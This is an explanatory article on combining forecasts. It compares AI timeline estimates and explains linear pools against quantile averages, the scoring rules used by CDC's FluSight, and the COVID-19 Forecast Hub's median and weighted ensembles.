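# What epidemic and climate ensembles teach about combining AI timeline and risk models

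## What an ensemble forecast is, and why AI forecasts are hard to combine

An ensemble is a single forecast that combines the forecasts of several models or people. Ensembles are common in weather forecasting, climate science and economics, and epidemiologists have adopted them over the last decade. Many epidemiologists now work through hubs, as *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) calls them. A hub collects forecasts of the same quantities in one format, combines them and scores them against what happened.

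Forecasts of advanced AI also come from a mixture of models and people. Some are timelines, which predict when AI will reach a defined capability, and others estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But forecasters seldom put these forecasts in a common form, weight them by a stated rule or score them.

The classic argument for combining forecasts comes from a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) credits it with showing that an average of two independent forecasts can be more accurate than either alone. Suppose two forecasts have no systematic bias, their errors are unrelated, and their average squared errors are 4 and 8. Their average then has an average squared error of (4 + 8)/4 = 3, lower than either. Averaging improves on the better forecast as long as the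 worse one's average squared error is less than three times as large. If the two forecasts always make the same error, averaging gains nothing. Both must also be forecasts of the same thing, which is the first difficulty in combining AI forecasts.

### Current estimates side by side

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They cover expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, extrapolations of measured trends, and compute-centric models, which project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. Estimates of catastrophe often multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that advanced AI arrives by some date, the chance that people lose control of it if it arrives, and the chance that the loss is permanent.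 The result is a single probability, with no distribution over dates.

Several recent timelines show how much the targets vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, aggregates predictions from more than 1,800 participants on each of its two main questions about general AI. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) come from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

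| Source and date of forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence: machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor, which requires economic deployment as well as capability | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
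| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI: someone announces a system that meets a list of capability thresholds | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "General" AI: a harder list, which includes robotics | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC): an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
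| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

An average of the right-hand column would have no meaning because the forecasts use different criteria. The Metaculus questions depend on a public announcement, the institute's on whether most of its own panelists agree that AGI exists, and the AI Futures Project's milestones on what a company would prefer to do with its staff. Even the two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years.

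Even a well-defined figure may need converting before it can be combined with others. The institute's 2050 is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, and multiplying the two percentages gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The result is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The chance then reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s.

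### Parameters, structure and choices

Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues observe that even colleagues who share a background and an employer, and who see the same evidence, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. They can disagree about the numbers that go into a model, the model itself, or what governments and companies will decide to do.

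Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers used in a model. For example, one method in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues extrapolates the "research taste" of AI systems, roughly their skill at choosing which research to pursue. Its central date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for this uncertainty.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which mechanisms and equations are right. For the same target, extrapolating from workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. A version of the group's full model, which includes the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration. The choice of method moves the date by well over a year, but structure doesn't explain the whole difference because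 the methods also use different data. The methods also aren't independent in the sense that Bates and Granger's result requires, since the forecasters name one METR report as the biggest single influence on their change of view.

The line between parameters and structure can be hard to draw in practice. METR points to one parameter in the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's main timeline model, that moves the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It is formally just one of 33 parameters, but it determines whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, which is a question about how AI progress works. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model since April 2025 also shifted the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly because the model now treats AI's automation of AI research differently.

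AI timelines also depend on future choices, such as whether a government will restrict AI progress, which we cannot predict from data about that progress. Howerton and colleagues distinguish forecasts, which concern what will happen, from scenario projections, which concern what would happen if stated assumptions held. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about which of these it was producing. Its documentation implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then its dates have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them scenario projections. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, asked its panel what will happen. Pooling the two sets of results would mix answers to different questions, even if both used the same definition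 of the milestone.

### What makes a forecast good

A point forecast is a single value, while a probabilistic forecast spreads probability over all possible values. Forecasters often summarize a probabilistic forecast by its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. In the institute's survey, the 25% quantile of the conditional arrival date is 2039, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2050.

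Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. A forecaster's 95% intervals should contain 95% of outcomes. If they contain only 70%, the forecaster is overconfident, and if they contain every outcome over a long run, they are probably too wide.

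A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow they are regardless of the outcome. Howerton and colleagues quote the combined standard as "maximize sharpness, subject to calibration". Forecasters also compare their models with a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast such as "next week will be like this week". Shandross and colleagues mention West Nile virus in the United States, where the historical average of cases beat most of the models and the ensemble too.

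All of these measures need a series of outcomes, since one observation can hardly show whether a distribution had the right width. Influenza forecasters get a new number every week, but AGI, on any one definition, arrives only once, and by then the forecast is no longer needed. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without scores, researchers have to rely much more on theory when choosing how to combine forecasts.

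### Two ways to average distributions

The two standard ways to average probabilistic forecasts can give very different results from the same inputs. Let F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on be the components' cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability each assigns to an outcome of x or less, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be weights that add up to 1.

The linear pool averages the probabilities at each value:

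F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The quantile average, also called the Vincent average, averages the values at each quantile. If Q₁(θ) is the value below which the first component puts a share θ of its probability, then:

Q(θ) = w₁Q₁(θ) + w₂Q₂(θ) + … + wₙQₙ(θ)

Both rules give the same mean, the weighted average μ of the component means. They differ in spread. With μᵢ for the mean and σᵢ² for the variance of component i, the variance of the linear pool is:

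σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average of the components' variances. The right-hand sum is the variance of their means, which measures the disagreement between components. The variance of the quantile average has no general formula, but it never exceeds the linear pool's. When all the components are normal distributions (bell curves), the quantile average is normal too, and its standard deviation is the average of theirs.

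Howerton and colleagues illustrate the rules with two equally weighted normal forecasts of the number of cases in an outbreak. Forecast A has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and forecast B has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability of 110 cases or fewer is 84% under A and 2% under B, so the linear pool puts it at their average, 43%. The 90% quantile is 112.8 cases for A and 126.4 for B, so the quantile average puts it at 119.6. Repeating the first calculation at every value gives the full distribution for the linear pool, and repeating the second at every quantile gives it for the quantile average.

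The average of the two variances, 100 and 25, is 62.5. Each mean is 10 away from the common mean of 110, so the variance of the means is 100. The linear pool therefore has a variance of 162.5 and a standard deviation of about 12.7.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Shape | Normal | Normal | Two humps, near 100 and 120 | Normal |
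| 95% interval | 80 to 120 | 110 to 130 | 84 to 128 | 95 to 125 |
| Chance of more than 125 | 0.6% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

A planner would care most about the bottom row. If every case needs a hospital bed and there are 125 beds, the estimated risk of running out is almost four times as high with the linear pool as with the quantile average.

The two formulas reflect different views of why forecasts differ. The linear pool treats each component as a possible account of the future, one of which may be right, so it keeps their disagreement. The quantile average treats each component as a noisy copy of a single correct distribution, so high and low forecasts should cancel out. Neither rule is reliable in all conditions. A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide unless the forecasts are identical, though the extra width can help when the components are overconfident. The COVID-19 Scenario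 Modeling Hub later had to choose between the rules without outcomes to test them on.

### An early date and a late one

The choice of combination rule matters more when the component forecasts are further apart. As an example, suppose two invented forecasts, deliberately set far apart, predict the year in which AI reaches some defined capability. In the early model, AI speeds up AI research, and the arrival date is normally distributed with a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years. In the late model, bottlenecks slow progress, and the date is normally distributed with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 6 years. The two forecasts again have equal weights.

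| | Early model | Late model | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2030 | 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Standard deviation (years) | 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Arrival before 2035 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 11% |
| Arrival from 2035 to 2045 | 1% | 20% | 10% | 79% |
| Arrival after 2045 | 0% | 80% | 40% | 11% |

The quantile average puts 79% of its probability on 2035 to 2045, a period to which the early model gives almost no probability and the late model gives little. If one of the two mechanisms is right, that forecast is confident but bad. A government that relied on it would see an 11% chance of arrival before 2035, although arrival by then is nearly certain under one of the two models. The linear pool gives 50% for the same period. But if both models were rough attempts at the same calculation, and differed only because errors in their inputs pushed them in opposite directions,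 it would be sensible to expect arrival in the middle years.

The linear pool also has a weakness here, because no single date summarizes it well. Its mean is 2040, which falls in a decade to which it assigns little probability. Its median is 2035, but only because the weights are exactly equal. With 55% of the weight on the early model, the median moves to about 2033, and with 45% it moves to 2042. A ten-point change in how much to trust the early model therefore moves the median by nine years, but it changes the probability of arrival before 2035 by only about ten points. When forecasts disagree this much, the probability of arrival by a given year is a more stable summary than the median.

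*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each account for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts across all its questions. If those halves correspond to the two terms in the linear pool's variance, a quantile average of normal forecasts would have a standard deviation at most about 70% of the pool's. This gap is smaller than in the invented example, but an average over all questions may hide much wider disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

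AI timelines raise another difficulty that case counts do not, because the event may never happen. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and no dates beyond that, the forecast has no 90% quantile, so the quantile average is undefined above the 80% level. The linear pool can still average the chance of arrival by any year up to 2100.

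## FluSight: common targets and proper scores for influenza forecasts

Influenza returns almost every winter, so forecasters don't have to allow for an event that may never come. Clinics and hospitals report flu every week, and anyone can compare a short-range forecast with the outcome about a month later. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a forecasting challenge, now known as FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little flu circulated.

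### From contest to hub

*Results from the … Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) describes the first challenge, which CDC announced in November 2013. Contestants had to forecast the start, peak, length and intensity of the season nine times, at two-week intervals from early December to late March. CDC checked the forecasts against data from ILINet, a network of more than 2,900 outpatient providers who report each week how many of their patients have an influenza-like illness. It also defined each target so that it could be measured with ILINet data. For example, the season started in the first week that influenza-like illness rose above 2.0% of visits nationally and stayed there for at least two more weeks.

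The scoring was much looser. Three judges, two from CDC and one from a university, scored each entry out of 100, giving up to 65 points for the accuracy, timeliness and reliability of the forecasts and the rest for methodology and geographic scope. Nine teams met all the requirements, and a team from Columbia University won the $75,000 prize. In the first round of forecasts, the median forecast put the peak in late January, about five weeks too late, and only one forecast in 13 came within a week of the actual peak.

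Over the next two seasons CDC replaced judges with set rules. It introduced a logarithmic score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz et al., 2019). Teams now divided the possible outcomes into bins and gave each bin a probability. CDC also chose in advance which edition of the data to score forecasts against, because providers revise their figures after first publication. For 2015–16 it chose the edition for week 28, in mid-July, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff et al., 2019). That season's FluSight ensemble was a linear pool with equal weights, the plain average of all the submitted distributions.

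The COVID-19 pandemic changed when people went to the doctor, and the new virus caused many of the same symptoms as influenza, so ILINet became harder to interpret. In 2021–22 CDC switched to a new target, the weekly number of hospital patients admitted with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for the first two seasons with this target. Each week, teams forecast admissions one to four weeks ahead for the country, the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. They gave 23 quantiles for each forecast, from 1% to 99%. To enter the ensemble, a forecast had to include all 23 and arrive by the deadline. CDC keeps the forecasts in a public GitHub repository, and they are also in the public Zoltar archive, so outsiders can recompute the scores or test new ways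 of combining old forecasts.

The ensemble changed with the format and now takes the median of the submitted values at each quantile. This is close to a quantile average but less sensitive to one extreme forecast. FluSight has therefore used versions of both combination methods, first averaging probabilities and later combining quantiles.

### The multibin dispute

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score has this property. If a forecast gives probability pᵧ to the bin y that contains the outcome, then:

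log score = ln(pᵧ)

A forecaster who gave the correct bin a probability of 1 scores zero, and lower probabilities give increasingly negative scores. Between 2015–16 and 2018–19, however, FluSight used a "multibin" version that also gave credit for near misses, by adding the probabilities of the d bins on either side:

multibin score = ln(pᵧ₋d + … + pᵧ + … + pᵧ₊d)

For the peak week, d was 1. For illness rates, which had bins 0.1 percentage points wide, d was 5 in later seasons, so any probability assigned to rates within half a percentage point of the outcome counted in full.

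*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) showed that this change made the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability one third. The forecaster can report this honestly or claim to be certain of week 4. The table compares the two reports under both scores, using FluSight's rule that no score could fall below −10.

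| Peak week | Multibin, honest report | Multibin, "certainly week 4" | Log score, honest report | Log score, "certainly week 4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −10 |
| Average | −0.27 | 0 | −1.10 | −6.67 |

In one of Bracher's examples, a falsely certain forecast does at least as well as an honest one under the multibin score whatever happens, and better in two cases out of three. Under the ordinary log score, the same forecast has a very poor expected score. The multibin score in effect blurs a forecast before scoring it, so forecasters can gain by making their forecasts too sharp. The report with the best expected score can even give no probability to the outcome that the forecaster considers most likely. In another example, the forecaster gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth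 each, but the best report puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4.

Bracher then applied the method to real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. Sharpening them improved the average score on all seven national targets. For illness rates one week ahead, the score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is like raising the typical probability within the credited range from 74% to 83%. The altered forecasts had spikes with gaps between them and would have been little use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but saw a risk that teams would do it unknowingly, since modelers often tune their models to the organizers' score.

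The organizers already knew that the score was improper and had chosen it for practical reasons. They wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", and for most planning purposes it hardly matters if flu peaks in one week or the next. A score that accepts near misses is also less sensitive to small revisions in the ILINet data. The score is easy to explain too, because undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability that a team assigned to being about right. Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019), a group that included two CDC scientists, defended the organizers' approach in *Reply to Bracher* as a way to make scores interpretable for public health.

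Both sides had a point, but the organizers didn't need an improper score to meet their aims. A hub can rank teams by a proper score and separately tell officials how much probability fell near the outcome, which is roughly what Bracher recommended. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (2022) records that from 2019–20, FluSight gave credit only for the bin that contained the outcome. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (2021) attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the organizers' response. FluSight kept the floor of −10, and a log score with a floor is also technically improper, but it gives forecasters a reason to misreport probabilities only for outcomes they consider thousands to one against.

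### The weighted interval score

The log score needs a probability for the exact outcome, which a list of quantiles doesn't provide. Bins would have been awkward for hospital admissions anyway, since a small state may have a handful in a week when the whole country has tens of thousands. CDC instead adopted the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower values are better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

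The calculation starts with a single interval from l to u. Let y be the outcome, and let α be the probability that the forecast leaves outside the interval, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. The interval score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y falls inside. The first term penalizes wide intervals and the second penalizes misses, more heavily when the forecaster claimed more confidence. The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

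WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the penalty. Each interval therefore adds αₖ/2 times its width to the weighted sum, plus the distance from the observed value to the nearer endpoint if the value falls outside the interval.

Suppose two forecasts of hospital admissions both have a median of 100. Forecast A is narrow, with a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 150. Forecast B is wider, with a 50% interval of 70 to 130 and a 95% interval of 30 to 190. Each forecast has two intervals, so the sum in the weighted interval score is divided by 2.5.

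| | A, if 170 occur | B, if 170 occur | A, if 105 occur | B, if 105 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the distance from the median | 35 | 35 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% interval: a quarter of the width, plus the miss | 10 + 50 | 15 + 40 | 10 | 15 |
| 95% interval: a fortieth of the width, plus the miss | 2.5 + 20 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Sum | 117.5 | 94 | 15 | 21.5 |
| WIS | 47 | 37.6 | 6 | 8.6 |

Forecast A scores 2.6 points better than B when admissions are close to the median, and B scores 9.4 points better otherwise. If these were the only two possible outcomes, A would have the better average score as long as admissions were 170 less than about 22% of the time. A forecaster who narrows the intervals to look confident will score slightly better in most weeks but much worse in a few.

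The WIS also accounts for how far a forecast is from the outcome, which the log score ignores. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a sharper one with a mean of 80, when the outcome is 190. The lower forecast gets a slightly better log score, because its wider spread gives 190 a little more probability. The higher forecast gets a better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to the *Correction* that Bracher, Ray and colleagues published in 2022. If the numbers were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the higher forecast and 118 with the lower, both far short of the 190 needed. The WIS thus rewards forecasts for being close, as the FluSight organizers had wanted, without rewarding dishonest reports.

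One drawback of the WIS is that it is in the same units as the data, so places with many admissions dominate an average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) examines scoring the logarithms of the counts instead, and CDC used that method to evaluate the 2023–24 season.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Mathis and colleagues compared 23 models in 2021–22 and 18 in 2022–23, including the ensemble and a baseline that projected the latest week's admissions forward. Six models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, and its average scores were 18% and 23% better than the baseline's, respectively.

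The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. The model that came first in 2022–23, a mechanistic model from Northeastern University, had done slightly worse than the baseline the season before. Only one model, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the ensemble in both seasons. The ensemble also did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 jurisdictions in the first season and in all 52 in the second, more than any single model did. An official choosing a forecast before the season began would have had good reason to choose the ensemble.

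But the ensemble was overconfident, especially at longer range. In 2021–22 its 95% intervals contained 89.6% of outcomes one week ahead and 83.7% four weeks ahead. In 2022–23 coverage was 85.7% at one week and 77.9% at four. Coverage was much lower in some weeks. Flu arrived unusually early in 2022, and in late November the one-week-ahead intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of jurisdictions. Four-week-ahead coverage fell to 15% in the worst week of that season. Mathis and colleagues suggest that the short history of the admissions data contributed to the poor calibration.

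Later results were better. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24, losing only to a University of Massachusetts model trained on other flu records that went back further. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* that the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories covered 81.2% of outcomes in 2022–23, 92.1% in 2023–24 and 91.4% in 2024–25. In 2024–25 its average WIS was 75, against 125 for the baseline. But according to *season summary 2025*, from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group, the best model's average score was still about 9% better than the ensemble's, and most models' 95% intervals were too narrow.

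Forecasts have remained less accurate when admissions change quickly. In 2023–24 the ensemble's 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. CDC noted this loss of accuracy again during the 2025–26 season, in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026*. Current forecasts are wide even at short range. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on December 4, combines 53 forecasts from 43 groups and gives a range of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions for the week ending December 19.

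### Thousands of scores, ten seasons

A team that submitted every state-level forecast in 2022–23 received 6,240 scores, one for each combination of 30 weekly rounds, 52 jurisdictions and four horizons. With thousands of scores, CDC can detect intervals whose coverage is a few percentage points too low, and can identify where and how far ahead a model fails. The public archive also let Bracher test his objection to the multibin score on real forecasts.

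But the 6,240 scores are far from independent. Each week's admissions count up to four times, once for each horizon, and an early epidemic can make forecasts fail in most states at once, as it did in November 2022. The number of seasons therefore matters more than the number of scores when judging which kind of model to trust. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons up to 2024–25 and reports that no type of model was consistently the best, while CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was statistically significant in only four seasons. Practice and regular feedback may explain it, but the same pattern would appear if weaker teams dropped out.

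## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: a simple median and its shared errors

Flu forecasters can draw on many past seasons. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 forecasters had a few weeks of data on a new virus, and its spread depended on government policies and public behavior that kept changing. Their position was closer to that of AI forecasters, except that they could score their forecasts against new outcomes every week.

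The CDC launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 with Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. For the first month, the organizers downloaded forecasts that teams had published online and converted them to a common format. From May, teams had to convert their own. Any team could take part, with any method or data, as long as it followed the format and attached a short description of its model. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists 110 models and more than 92 million predictions by May 2022. The public archive records when each forecast arrived, so anyone can check that it came before the outcome. The organizers didn't collect the models' code, which later made it hard to tell why some models did better than others.

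The organizers asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way policy and behavior might change. But most teams made assumptions about those changes, stated or unstated. AI timelines also differ in their assumptions, and these differences probably matter more over years than over the one to four weeks that the hub usually covered.

At first the hub's ensemble averaged the teams' forecasts at each quantile, with equal weights. In July 2020 the organizers switched to the median at each quantile, which FluSight later used too. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or odd data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's reported deaths spiked, and some teams' forecasts then differed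 by orders of magnitude. If five teams forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,084 but the median is 110.

A sister hub for 32 European countries made the same switch a year later, for the same reason. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that using the median instead of the mean improved the European ensemble more than any choice of weights did.

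### Deaths: rarely the best forecast, seldom a poor one

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths, including the hub's own ensemble and a baseline like FluSight's, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They used a relative version of the WIS that adjusts for the difficulty of the forecasts each team made, because teams skipped some weeks and places. The baseline scores 1, and lower is better.

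| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

The ensemble outperformed the best single model by only about 3%. But nobody could have known in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and 9 of the 26 individual models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was also the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

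The evaluators then ranked the models on each of about 17,000 outcomes. The ensemble was the only model to finish in the top half more than 75% of the time, yet it made the best forecast less often than any other model. This pattern is partly a result of arithmetic. If the outcome is above the median of a set of point forecasts, the median is closer to it than every forecast below the median, so the median does at least as well as half of the set. This is true even when the forecasts are bad, so the ensemble's average score is better evidence of skill than its consistent rank.

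Its average performance also hides poor results at important moments. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was receding. In some waves, including one in North Dakota and one in Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their average scores were 2.9 to 4 times worse than at one week, mainly because the teams gave too little probability to a new rise in deaths.

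### Cases: unreliable when they were changing fast

Case forecasts were much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million of them. Only 7 of 22 models, including the hub's ensemble, beat the baseline at state level. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was below 50% even for forecasts one week ahead.

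Deaths are easier to forecast because people usually test positive some time before they die, so a rise in reported cases gives warning of a rise in deaths. Forecasters had no equally good early sign of a rise in cases, and many extended the recent trend. Forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak of a wave, just before cases began to fall. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most models even though it always predicts no change, and its only advantage was its wider intervals.

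The hub and CDC responded by publishing less. In September 2021 the organizers removed case forecasts more than one week ahead, and hospitalization forecasts more than 14 days ahead, from the main ensemble. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts altogether that December. In the last set it posted, the number of reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon. CDC could make these decisions because it had scores for each horizon.

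Combining the forecasts by median contributed to the failure. Ray and colleagues point out that taking the median at each quantile gives intervals about as wide as a typical component model's, whereas a linear pool's intervals would have widened when the models disagreed. But a linear pool would also have been more affected by the extreme forecasts that had led the organizers to adopt the median.

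The median can also hide a correct forecast that only one model makes. In July 2021 one model in the hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth of cases at the start of the Delta wave. One model barely moves a median of about 30, whereas a linear pool would have given at least some probability to rapid growth. A median would likewise hide the forecast of an AI timeline model that was alone in predicting very fast or very slow progress.

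### Weighting models by past performance

The organizers also tried giving more weight to models with better records. Ray and colleagues call these ensembles "trained" and those that treat all models alike "untrained". They tested many versions during the pandemic, and their main one worked as follows.

Each week they calculated every model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both had made. They took the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divided it by the baseline's figure, so that the baseline again scored 1. They then kept the ten best models and gave model m, with relative WIS rₘ, the weight:

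wₘ = exp(−λrₘ) / [exp(−λr₁) + exp(−λr₂) + … + exp(−λr₁₀)]

The number λ controls how strongly the weights favor the better models. If λ is zero, all the weights are equal. Each week the organizers tried a range of values and kept the one that would have given the ensemble the best score over the previous 12 weeks. Finally, for each quantile, they ordered the models' forecasts from lowest to highest and took the weighted median, the forecast at which the running total of the weights reaches one half.

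The table shows the effect of λ on five invented models.

| Relative WIS of model | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 29% | 43% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 13% | 6% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, the best model has more than half the weight, so it practically determines the weighted median by itself. From January 2022, the organizers prevented this by considering only values of λ that gave no model more than 30% of the weight. In this example, the cap would rule out any λ above about 2.3.

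To avoid hindsight in the tests, the organizers also calculated the weights from the data as they stood on each forecast date. An ensemble trained on revised counts would have used information that nobody had at the time.

Weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths up to April 2021, while the organizers were developing the method. They then fixed the design and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved forecasts of deaths, with the trained ensemble beating the untrained median in nearly every week. For cases, however, the trained ensemble's average WIS was worse than the median's by about 2,400 reported cases.

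For deaths, a few models stayed accurate, notably Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, so past accuracy helped predict future accuracy. For cases, models went quickly from best to worst. After Karlen-pypm correctly predicted the Delta wave's growth in July 2021, the trained ensemble began to give it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score in the hub. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which caught the rise of Omicron and then overshot the peak. Ray and colleagues calculated the best possible weights in hindsight and found that one week's weights only weakly predicted the next week's.

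Capping each model's weight would have prevented much of the damage. In a retrospective test, a cap of 20% or 30% gave the best results for cases and made little difference for deaths. The hub adopted the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021 and kept the untrained median for cases. In Europe the trained ensembles did worse for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with hardly any forecasts to combine.

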